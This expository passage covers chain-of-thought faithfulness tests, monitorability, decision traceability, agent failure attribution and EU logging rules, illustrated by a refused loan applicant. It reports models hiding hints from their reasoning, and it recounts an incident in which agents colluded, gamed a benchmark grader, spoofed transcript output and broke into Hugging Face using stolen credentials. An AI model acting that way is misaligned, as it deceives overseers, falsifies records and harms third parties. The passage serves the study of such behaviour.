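Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes their six kinds of hint. The prompt might say that an expert favoured an option, or that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The options might be reordered so that the hinted wrong answer always came first. The answer might also appear in the question's metadata, in the rules of an automated grader, or in an answer key obtained without permission. When a hint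 changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

Young applied the same six categories to 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights. Across 498 questions, 10,276 answers changed to match a hint. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models did not do consistently better. Acknowledgment rates also varied widely by kind of hint. The rate was 79.4% for the stolen answer key but only 35.5% for the claim that the model had given the same answer before.

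These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues, 74.8% in Young's, and 59% in a study by Chua and Evans that Barez and colleagues cite. Young suggests that his score may be higher because his hints were more explicit, his criterion for an acknowledgment was broader, and the supplier may have updated the model. He also scored his data in two ways. In the first, he searched the reasoning for phrases such as "the professor believes" and consulted a panel of language models only if he found none. In the second, he asked a single language model whether the reasoning relied on the hint. For hints from an expert, the first method gave 97.3% and the second 53.9%. Reasoning that mentions the professor but presents the answer as independently reached could count as an acknowledgment under the first method but not the second.

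A customer may see only a model's final answer, not its reasoning. Using keyword searches, Young found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. An answer to a multiple-choice question may need only one letter, so an omission there is weaker evidence of a misleading explanation. Still, a bank that stored the reasoning but sent a rejected applicant only the conclusion could hold information about the decision that she would never see.

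### Newer models and less direct hints

In the most recent replication, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions, with a wrong answer in a block of metadata as a hint. Each model could usually answer its questions without help, which mattered because using a hint is reasonable when a model can't answer the question without one.

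Dhoot and colleagues measured the share of questions on which a model chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint, then subtracted the share on which it chose the same option when given no hint. The difference ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. These figures are based on all the questions, whereas the 25% and 39% from 2025 are shares of the changed answers, so comparing them can't show whether models have improved.

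The study also found that how often a model followed hints did not predict how often it left them out of its reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often but ranked in the middle for omitting them. GPT-5.5 followed hints only moderately often, but when it did, it omitted them more often than any other model. A bank that measured only how easily staff notes swayed a model would learn little about whether the model's reasoning mentioned those notes.

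In all these tests the hint came with the question, but a model working as an agent may instead find influential information in an email, a search result or a stored note. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models with information about a person's preferences, such as whether they were liberal or conservative. The same wording appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

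Gema and colleagues required the reasoning to record a decision to adapt the answer to the preference, not just mention the preference. All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the information came through a tool, and also when they had to infer it. Among answers that followed the preference, the gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Instructing the models to name the source of all relevant information narrowed a related gap for seven models but widened it for four. A good score on the ordinary hint test could therefore be misleading for a bank's agent that searches a customer's file.

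### Omission and unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. They reason that turning a network's parallel computation into a short text always loses something, so leaving out a hint doesn't by itself make the remaining steps false. In some of the models they studied, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. Models also acknowledged hints more often when given more computation to answer, as much as 90% of the time in some settings.

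They also found that a hint could affect the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning didn't mention the hint. The manager's note might lead the model to write at length about the applicant's short time in her job, and that passage might then lead to the refusal. The passage would be a real cause of the refusal, but the applicant would not learn from it why the model had emphasized her short time in the job.

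Part of this dispute is over the definition of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues require completeness, so they count an explanation with a critical omission as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava treat completeness and faithfulness as separate properties. Their distinction is useful to someone who wants to repair a model, because omissions and invented steps need different remedies. It is less useful to the applicant. If the manager's note reversed the decision, she needs to know about the note, and an explanation that accurately discussed her employment but left out the note would lead her to object to the wrong thing.

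Barez and colleagues argue, more narrowly than their title suggests, that a chain of thought can be part of an explanation but is not sufficient unless someone verifies it by other means. Many researchers skip that verification. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify extracts from 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought, and it labelled 21.7% of the papers as relying on the text as a true account of the model's computation. Among medical papers, the share was 14 out of 35. The overall figure is an estimate because the classifier read extracts rather than whole papers, but they checked the papers in medicine and other high-stakes fields more closely.

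People can also give unreliable accounts of their own decisions, but Barez and colleagues argue that in critical fields others can check those accounts against documents and other evidence. They add that people don't normally undergo training that separates their reasoning from their words, whereas developers can cause this separation in a model, even by accident. A model's activity can also be inspected in ways that a loan officer's thoughts cannot, legally or morally.

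### Legibility, coverage and monitorability

A chain of thought can be useful without being fully faithful, so researchers also measure its legibility (how well a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides instructions for a grader to score the two independently.

The grader scores legibility from the point of view of the person who wrote the prompt. It checks grammar and vocabulary, whether the reasoning is in the same language as the prompt, and whether that person could understand it. The quality of the reasoning doesn't affect this score. The coverage score measures whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its final output. Reasoning in the wrong language can score 0 for legibility and still get full marks for coverage. An admission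 that the model guessed at random on a multiple-choice question can also get full marks for coverage, because there is no further reasoning to report.

Four possible texts before the applicant's refusal show how these scores differ from faithfulness.

| Text | Faithful? | Legible to her? | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic ending in −4, which the model used | Yes | Yes | Full |
| The same arithmetic in a language she can't read | Yes | No | Full |
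| "One missed payment", with the other steps left out | Only in part | Yes | Partial |
| The full arithmetic, when the manager's note decided the result | No | Yes | Full to a grader who sees only the text |

The last text would score well for both legibility and coverage. Its written steps are enough to reach a refusal, and a grader who reads them can't tell that the model didn't use them. High scores therefore can't replace the hint test. Low scores are more informative, because a text that nobody can follow, or that omits the steps to its conclusion, can't serve as an explanation even if everything in it is true.

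Monitorability here means how well a monitor (a person or another model) can detect or predict a system's behaviour from its reasoning. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. A monitor looking for fraud may need only one revealing sentence, even if the rest of the reasoning is incomplete. OpenAI has published 13 evaluations of how well monitors can predict a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. According to a summary by Winsome Marketing, OpenAI found that reading the reasoning worked much better than watching the model's actions alone, and that longer reasoning generally helped.

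Gema and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. They asked a monitoring model to judge how far an answer had been adapted to someone's preference, and scored its judgements on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With both the answer and the reasoning, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73. Adding the reasoning raised its score by at most 0.019, and made no clear difference when the preference came through a tool. The reasoning may have added little because the final answer in this test already shows which side the model took. The value of reading the reasoning depends on which behaviour the monitor is meant to detect.

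### Reasoning too complex to do silently

The main argument for relying on chains of thought is that a model can compute only so much without writing. A standard language model does a fixed amount of processing before it produces each piece of text. If a task needs more successive steps than that processing allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them. The text is then part of the computation, so anyone who reads it sees at least some of the work. In 2025 Emmons and colleagues argued on these grounds that models would struggle to hide reasoning that depends on such steps.

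Dhoot and colleagues tested this by making the hint harder to use. They gave the model a rule for calculating the wrong answer instead of stating it. For example, the rule might be to number the letters from A = 0, add X and D, and take the remainder after dividing by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, which corresponds to option C.

With complex hints, the rate at which most models chose the hinted answer without showing the calculation fell to about the level expected with no hint. GPT-5.5's excess over that level dropped from 0.38 with the simple hint to 0.05 with the complex one. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but its reasoning almost always showed the calculation. Qwen3.5-122B was the clearest exception, with an excess of 0.17, though it was given a different kind of puzzle from the other models.

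The result supports Emmons and colleagues, but it has another possible explanation. A model may fail to follow a complex hint because it can't work out the answer without writing out its reasoning, or because it is less inclined to use a hint that takes effort. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

They also measured how much each model needed to write by comparing its accuracy in decoding a hint with written reasoning to its accuracy when it had to answer at once. On multiplication of large numbers, writing improved accuracy by 0.44 to 0.56 for GPT-5.5, but by no more than 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Models therefore differ in how much they can work out without writing. *Think Fast* (2026) measured this limit with chains of linked facts and found that the best models could reliably follow five or six links without writing.

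This limits how far the argument applies to the refused applicant. Scoring her application takes a few multiplications, two additions or subtractions and a comparison with 20. A capable model might well do all of this without writing it out, so the written arithmetic could have no effect on the result. The argument is stronger for a long financial forecast or a plan that an agent has to carry through many stages.

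Models often wrote out their use of a hint even when they could have decoded it silently. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made this a habit. Their study of OLMo-3, whose developers publish versions of the model from successive stages of training, suggests that the habit can change. After training on example answers, the model followed a simple hint in 19% of its attempts, and its reasoning left out the hint in about 43% of those cases, after a correction for chance. A later stage, in which the model learned from comparisons between better and worse responses, reduced hint-following to 15% but raised the omission rate to 57%. After this stage, the model often constructed a justification for the hinted answer. The study covered only one family of models and 100 questions, but it shows that training can make a model less susceptible to hints while making its reasoning less informative.

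Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought can be necessary on difficult tasks, and they want researchers to establish this task by task. They also cite evidence that the words may matter less than the argument assumes. In some experiments, models solved more problems when they could produce meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, before answering. Other models did about as well when trained on corrupted reasoning as on correct reasoning. Extra text gives a network more opportunities to compute, whatever the text means to a reader. So even if a model needs to write something, the text may not reveal its reasons to a person. The complex-hint results are reassuring because the judge checked that the steps of the calculation appeared in the text, but they cover only a few kinds of puzzle.

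New designs could also increase the amount of silent computation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used looped Transformers in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September. A looped design runs the same layers of the network repeatedly, which allows more processing between one piece of text and the next. The safety experts Fortune consulted worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read the reasoning at all. They did not claim that the technique had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

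OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Dhoot and colleagues, whose experiments did not include Astra, conclude that developers must make the case for monitoring separately for each model, because one model's need to write down its reasoning doesn't show that another model has the same need. A bank that had tested its supplier's model would have to repeat the tests after an upgrade.

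## Traceability: recording the steps of a decision

An upgrade can also leave the bank unable to explain its past decisions. Suppose it refuses the applicant in March and later changes the weight on missed payments from −30 to −5. When she complains in October, an employee types her details into the current software. The score is now 20 − 5 + 6 = 21, enough for approval. The employee can't tell whether the bank changed its formula, the credit data changed, or somebody overruled the software in March.

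A trace, the stored record of one decision, can settle this if it holds enough. For the refused loan, it might look like this.

| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 10:42 |
| Input as received | Income 40; missed payments 1; years in current job 3 |
| Data sources | Payslip; credit bureau file fetched at 10:41; application form |
| Model and version | Loan formula 1.3 (weights 0.5, −30 and 2) |
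| Settings | Approve at 20 points or more |
| Output | Score −4; refused |
| Human interventions | None |
| Responsible party | The loan officer, by name |

The bank needs the inputs because many applications lead to the same score. An applicant with an income of 52, one missed payment and no time in the job also scores −4, as does one with an income of 100, two missed payments and three years in the job. The bank also needs the values as it received them. If the credit bureau has since deleted the missed payment as an error, a fresh lookup returns zero, and even the old formula now gives 26. The employee can see from the stored file that the bank applied its formula correctly to wrong data.

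A changed setting can also hide a change in the software. If the bank had also raised the pass mark to 25, the new software would refuse the applicant with her 21 points, and an auditor who compared only the two decisions would conclude that nothing had changed. If the bank sent her a list of reasons, the trace should include the baseline used to produce them, since the average applicant changes over time.

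### Linking and protecting the records

The pieces of a trace often sit in different systems. A provenance graph joins them by recording where each item came from. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a common vocabulary for such graphs. PROV has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as the credit file, formula 1.3 or the refusal letter. An activity, such as the scoring at 10:42, happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity. It could be the loan officer, the bank or a piece of software, so the word is broader than in "AI agent".

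Typed links connect these items. A usage link runs from the scoring to the credit file and the formula, a generation link from the score to the scoring, and an association link from the scoring to the officer. An investigator can follow the links back from the letter to the credit file. If the bureau announces that it mixed up a batch of files, the bank can follow the links forward from those files to find every refusal that used them.

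A usage link doesn't show how much an item affected the decision. If the software loads the applicant's age but the formula doesn't use it, the graph still connects her age to the refusal.

The records are useful only if nobody has rewritten them. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, and practically any change to the file produces a different code. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's code from the entry and the code before it, so changing an old entry changes every later code.

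A toy version multiplies the previous code by 10, adds the new entry, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. Starting from zero, the entries 31, 58 and 12 get the codes 31, 77 and 6. If someone changes the 31 to 32, the codes become 32, 87 and 9. An auditor who kept a copy of the final code, 6, will notice the change. A forger could easily find another entry that gives the same code with the toy function, but this isn't feasible with a modern hash function.

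The auditor needs a copy of the codes, because a bank that held the only copy could alter an entry and recalculate the whole chain. The chain also does not protect against entries that were false from the start. If faulty software bases a decision on one missed payment but records zero, the chain preserves the false entry.

### Replaying a decision

An auditor can check a trace by replay, which means running the stored inputs through the stored version and comparing the result with the recorded one. The loan formula gives −4 every time. A language model's output usually varies between runs because of sampling, in which the model picks each piece of text at random, using probabilities it has calculated. Suppose a model would refuse an application in 90% of runs, but happened to approve it. There is a 35% chance that ten replays would all end in refusal, and the auditor might then wrongly suspect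 that somebody had changed the record.

To make a model's decision reproducible, developers can store the random numbers used to choose among its options, or have the model always take the most probable one. Small differences can remain because computer chips round their results and may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which can change the choice when two options are almost equally probable. A bank that rents its model may also be unable to repeat a decision because the supplier has withdrawn the version it used.

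External data causes a separate problem, because a credit bureau, search engine or currency service may return different data in October than it did in March. The bank can store whatever each service returned and feed it back during the replay. This works until the replayed system makes a request it didn't make the first time, for which the bank has no stored response. An agent with a 95% chance of repeating each of 25 choices would repeat them all in only about 28% of replays.

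An inexact replay still has some value, because an auditor can run the case a hundred times and report how often the system refuses it. The applicant would then know whether her refusal was typical or a matter of luck.

### Decisions spread over many steps

The bank's formula makes its decision in one calculation. An AI agent works in a loop. In the notation of Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, a run is a trajectory

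τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

where s is the agent's internal state at each step, a is its action, such as a call to a tool, and o is what it observes in return. Each state depends on earlier observations, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

A trace of an agent therefore has to cover more than input and output. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) includes in the trace the agent's goals, its beliefs about the world, its plans, its memory, what it sent to each tool and what came back. The survey also found that researchers had paid too little attention to what developers should record and how to verify it.

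Suppose the bank hands the refused applicant's case to three cooperating agents.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | Plans to fetch the applicant's credit history and job details |
| 2 | Search | Looks her up by name and opens the file of another woman with the same name |
| 3 | Search | Writes "one missed payment" to memory |
| 4 | Search | Reads her application form, and overlooks that the date of birth differs from the file |
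| 5 | Scoring | Runs the formula on 40, 1 and 3 and gets −4 |
| 6 | Writing | Drafts the refusal |

An attribution for step 5 still gives the missed payment −24 points. That is correct for the formula, but the mistake happened at step 2. With the right file, the applicant would have scored 26.

Chaduvula and colleagues compared attributions with diagnosis from traces. They first tested ordinary classifiers that sorted job advertisements into IT and non-IT. When they altered the text slightly, the ranking of influential words stayed fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.86 for a linear model and 0.61 for a small neural network. They then collected traces on two benchmarks, with one agent handling 50 airline customer-service tasks and another attempting 33 web research tasks.

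GPT-5 read each trace without being told whether the run had succeeded. It checked for six kinds of fault, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the state of the task. On the airline tasks, it found state-tracking faults in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Agents succeeded in 37.5% of runs with a state-tracking fault and 73.5% of runs without one.

Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no marks, one for each kind of fault. They trained a simple model to predict success from the marks and applied SHAP, an attribution method, to it. SHAP ranked the faults sensibly across all runs, with departures from the user's intent first and state-tracking errors second, but it could not identify where a particular run went wrong. They conclude that agents need explanations based on traces, with attribution as a supplementary summary.

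The conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment only weakly supports it. The six marks do not record the order of events, so no method could have found the faulty step from them. Attribution also depended on GPT-5's reading of the traces, since GPT-5 had supplied the marks. The study did not compare GPT-5's diagnoses with human labels of the faulty steps.

The samples are also small. The airline percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, although the study's summary lists 22 failures and 28 successes. Only two runs succeeded on the web tasks. GPT-5 found poor tool choices in 48% of the failures and in neither success, but if successful runs had the same 48% rate, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of finding none in two runs. Chaduvula and colleagues describe their evidence as mainly correlational. State-tracking faults may cause failure, or both may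 be more common on hard tasks.

They also propose a format for the records, the Minimal Explanation Packet. It combines the explanation, the evidence behind it, and signs of its reliability, such as the result of a replay. For the loan agents, the packet would hold the refusal letter, the credit file from step 2, and a note that the dates of birth don't match.

*Responsible generation and evaluation of agentic AI* (2026) addresses the same problem for reviewers who did not observe the run. It extends RAIDT, a framework named after responsibility, auditability, interpretability, dependability and traceability, into a toolkit for reviewing individual runs. The toolkit consists of a minimum pack of evidence, a sequence of steps for the reviewer, and a scale from 1 to 5 with a description of each score. It scores the quality of the evidence separately from whether the agent's decision was right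 or safe, so the loan agents could score well even for a wrong decision if it was well documented. The paper demonstrates the toolkit in three scenarios, which show how it would work, but an experiment with reviewers would be better evidence that it helps them.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Reading a long trace is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. In the loan case, this is step 2. Step accuracy is how often a method correctly identifies that step, and agent accuracy is how often it correctly identifies the agent responsible. A method that picked step 4 would identify the right agent but the wrong step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports a more lenient score that accepts answers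 within a fixed number of steps of the mistake step.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the first large test, the Who&When dataset, from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. They tried three ways of using language models to identify which agent made the mistake and at which step. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

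Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had people annotate 148 long traces for *TRAIL*. According to *CatchBench* (2026), these contained 841 errors, or between five and six per trace. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the 2025 scores are poor evidence of what a bank could achieve today. Model size may not be decisive. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a fairly small model, AgenTracer, that beat larger ones on Who&When after special training.

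Part of the difficulty is that many logs contain only what each agent wrote. In the loan case, such a log would include "one missed payment" at step 3 but not the credit file, so nobody could see that the file belonged to a different person. The bank's choice of what to log therefore limits which mistakes it can find. TraceElephant, the benchmark introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, stores more. *ReCast* (2026) describes it as recording the input, output and tool use for every action, along with the configuration of the whole system. *ReCast* used 175 failed runs from TraceElephant. They had 25.1 steps on average and up to 59. According to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), full traces improved results by as much as 76.5% over partial ones.

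The labels are also open to dispute. Replacing the file at step 2 would reverse the refusal, and so would noticing the mismatched dates at step 4 and searching again. Some researchers test a suspected cause by correcting it and replaying the run. Here that test would confirm both steps, and only the rule about the earliest error selects step 2. *Structural Baselines Matter* cites studies that treat labelling a single step as ill-posed for this reason. The annotators in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) marked every step that contributed to a failure. When an agent repeated a fruitless search, they marked each repetition after the first attempt. They discussed ambiguous runs until they agreed.

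A method can also score well without using the content of a run. If the labelled mistake were at step 2 in 40% of a benchmark's runs, a program that always answered "step 2" would be right 40% of the time. A method with 45% accuracy would be only five percentage points better. *Structural Baselines Matter* therefore reports accuracy as a gain over guesses based on position alone.

Researchers can avoid disputed labels of where a failure began by planting the errors themselves. *CatchBench* describes a collection of 12,326 agent runs with planted errors, drawn from 26 existing benchmarks. However, planted errors may be easier to find than the ones agents make themselves.

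### The Hugging Face records

The largest public test of agent records so far came from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a hacking benchmark found a way to communicate and together broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

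The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the agents' message board, with over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their raw chains of thought. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could also follow how the attack grew out of attempts to trick the program that graded the benchmark. They needed both sources because the board held the messages, while the transcripts held the actions and reasoning around them.

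METR tested how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. From this it estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts lacked small pieces, partly because the agents' computing environments had reset and erased recent history. Some agents had also communicated through other channels. Each transcript had an approximate start and end time, but the individual actions had no times, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

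Some entries were false because several agents had learned to make a transcript display one command while the computer ran another. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The cases it found were all small, obvious experiments, and their setup was visible in the transcript. But METR couldn't exclude subtler cases, because successful concealment might leave no evidence. A separate log, kept by a computer that the agents could not reach, would have been a better safeguard than a hash chain, which would not have helped because the entries were already false when the system first wrote them.

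The message board had a related weakness, because the agents had gained administrator access to the systems it ran on by 19 July and OpenAI did not copy it until 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the board in any important way, but could not rule it out. METR also never found out why so many agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July.

The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which used around $400,000 in computing credits and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

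The model also tended to accept the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make the deception clear. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models involved in the attack, so METR could not rule out deliberate distortion, though it noticed none. The findings about numbers and timing are therefore more reliable than the accounts of what agents intended, many of which the investigators could not check by hand.

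### Logging duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include systems for assessing credit, to build in logging. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation.

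The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance notes, goes beyond the article by applying a similar list to high-risk systems in general. For a loan, the Act doesn't specify which data to log, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* points out, so a bank has to infer from the purposes of logging that it needs to record a version number.

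Under Article 19, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers must keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A provider is the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name. Providers that are financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires. Article 26 imposes a six-month minimum on deployers, the organizations that use a system. The bank would be a deployer if it bought its model from a supplier, and generally both provider and deployer if it built its own.

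If the bank had to keep traces for only six months, it could have deleted the trace for the applicant who was refused in March by the time she complained in October.

None of these duties applies to credit systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a week earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them. The National Law Review gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit assessment, as 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The regulation cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

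Two of those standards concern logging. ISO/IEC 24970, the international one, sets general requirements for recording events in AI systems. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and connects it to the AI Act. Its May 2026 text, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has sections on choosing which events to log, reassessing that choice over time, storing and protecting logs, and privacy. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had become a final draft, while prEN 18229-1 had only reached the enquiry stage, at which national standards bodies comment. Until both are finished, a bank that wants to prepare can work from the purposes in Article 12 and the two drafts.

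Even a thorough technical log may leave out what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, times and model versions is not enough where people and AI share the work, because failures often come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. A loan log might contain the entry "approved by officer, 14:07" without showing whether the officer had opened the file or believed that a colleague had. The paper's claim that such logs fall short of Article 12 is an interpretation, since the article explicitly requires the names of human reviewers only for biometric systems. Its advice on what to record is sound, particularly for a bank that relies on its officers to catch mistakes.

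### The costs of a complete record

A trace detailed enough to reconstruct a loan decision contains the applicant's income, her payment history and perhaps her letter about why she paid late. A more complete trace exposes more of her personal information to bank staff and makes a leak more harmful. For this reason, data protection law can require the bank to delete personal details once it no longer needs them.

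Deletion conflicts with hash chaining, because removing an entry breaks the chain. One solution is to keep the personal data in a separate store and put only a hash of it, calculated with a secret random number, in the chain. The bank can then delete the data and the random number without breaking the chain. After that it can no longer replay the case, so the retention period has to reflect how long customers have to complain.

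Agents produce much longer traces than the loan formula, whose trace fits on a page. A bank could log every tool result and every change to an agent's memory, but its staff would soon have more logs than they could read. *TraceSIR* (2026) converts long traces into a shorter common format, from which language models write reports on single failures and on patterns across many. According to the paper, the quality of the reports depends on the models, and very large collections would need further layers of summary. After the Hugging Face attack, METR's investigators had trouble checking summaries of this kind. A bank that relies on them should also keep the full trace, so that someone can check it if an applicant disputes the summary.

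Recording more detail doesn't necessarily explain a decision. If the bank used a neural network, it could store every number the network calculated and reproduce the refusal exactly, and the applicant would still not know why she was refused. Adding the model's chain of thought to the record would give her written reasoning, but that reasoning might not reflect how the model reached its decision.

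Even with the simple formula, the trace does not explain the weights. It shows that formula 1.3 subtracted 30 points for a missed payment on 3 March, but not why the bank chose 30 or later decided that 5 was enough. If 5 is the better estimate of the risk, the applicant has grounds to call her refusal unreasonable, even though the record is complete and the arithmetic is correct. The evidence for her claim would be in the tests and approvals behind each version of the formula, which the bank has to keep separately from its records of individual loans.

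## From a record to someone who must answer

In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll holds that tracing a system means establishing how people built it and for what purpose, as well as how it worked. By this definition, the bank's file should also show why the bank subtracted 30 points for a missed payment and later only 5, including the tests and approvals behind each version of the formula.

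A fuller file still leaves the applicant without an answer. It can connect the 30 points to a study of past loans, but a person has to judge whether the study justified them. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) makes a similar point about software engineering. It quotes an international standard that defines traceability as the degree to which people can establish a relationship between items such as requirements and tests. Another definition goes further and requires each element of a product to establish its reason for existing, but the record does not show whether that reason is good.

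*Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) adds that whoever demands an answer needs records to work out who was responsible and what consequences should follow. Without the trace of the March decision, a court might still penalize the bank for keeping no record, but the applicant would never get an explanation of her refusal.

### An actor and a forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organization that must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or superior, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

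Scholars disagree about whether the consequences are essential. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes consequences because their possibility distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information. The forum doesn't have to impose consequences, or even have the direct power to do so. Many ombudsmen can't formally punish anyone, yet they often obtain redress for the people who complain to them. Bad publicity also counts as a consequence.

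On this definition, transparency alone isn't accountability, because publishing information doesn't ensure that any particular forum will examine it. The bank could leave its formula on its website for years without having to answer anyone's questions about it.

Bovens wrote about the institutions of the European Union, so applying his definition to a private bank extends it. He observes that when public agencies answer to their clients or to interest groups, those groups often have no power to judge or sanction them. The applicant is in much the same position with the bank. She can ask questions and take her business elsewhere, but she can't make the bank reconsider. She needs a stronger forum for that, such as an ombudsman, a data protection authority or a court.

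The bank also answers to several forums at once, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A court may ask whether the bank gave reasons, and a banking supervisor may ask whether missed payments predict default well enough to justify 30 points. The applicant wants to know whether the missed payment was hers. Kroll separates two of these questions, whether a system follows its rules and whether they are the right rules. Even if the bank applied formula 1.3 perfectly, the formula might be the wrong rule.

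The bank has to choose what to record before it knows what it will be asked. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) raises this difficulty for AI agents, since those giving and receiving an account may disagree about what is relevant.

### The applicant's complaint

Suppose the credit bureau mixed up two files, so that the missed payment belongs to another woman and the bank should have approved the loan.

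The bank first has to tell her that it has refused her and where she can complain. But a lender that shows its cheapest loan only to website visitors with high scores has turned the others away without telling them, so they can't object.

The applicant then needs reasons that she can dispute. If the bank writes that it subtracted 30 points for one missed payment, she can object because she knows she never missed one, but she has nothing to dispute if it writes only that she fell short of the pass mark.

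With access to the record, she can see that the bank took the incorrect figure from the bureau's file at 10:41 on 3 March. Without that entry, she might spend weeks collecting payslips to prove an income that nobody had questioned.

Next, a reviewer has to consider the applicant's evidence and be able to change the result. If the software accepts only the stored score, a loan officer who agrees with the applicant still can't approve the loan.

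The last requirement is a remedy, and approving the loan in October may not be enough. If she borrowed 10,000 elsewhere in March at 12% interest instead of the bank's 8%, and has repaid none of it, the refusal has cost her about 233 in extra interest by October. A full remedy would also cover that. The bank should also look for other customers whose files the bureau mixed up, since most of them will not have complained.

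### Legal duties to give reasons

European and American laws secure different parts of this sequence.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can get | Review by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved | Required if the decision is necessary for a contract or rests on consent |
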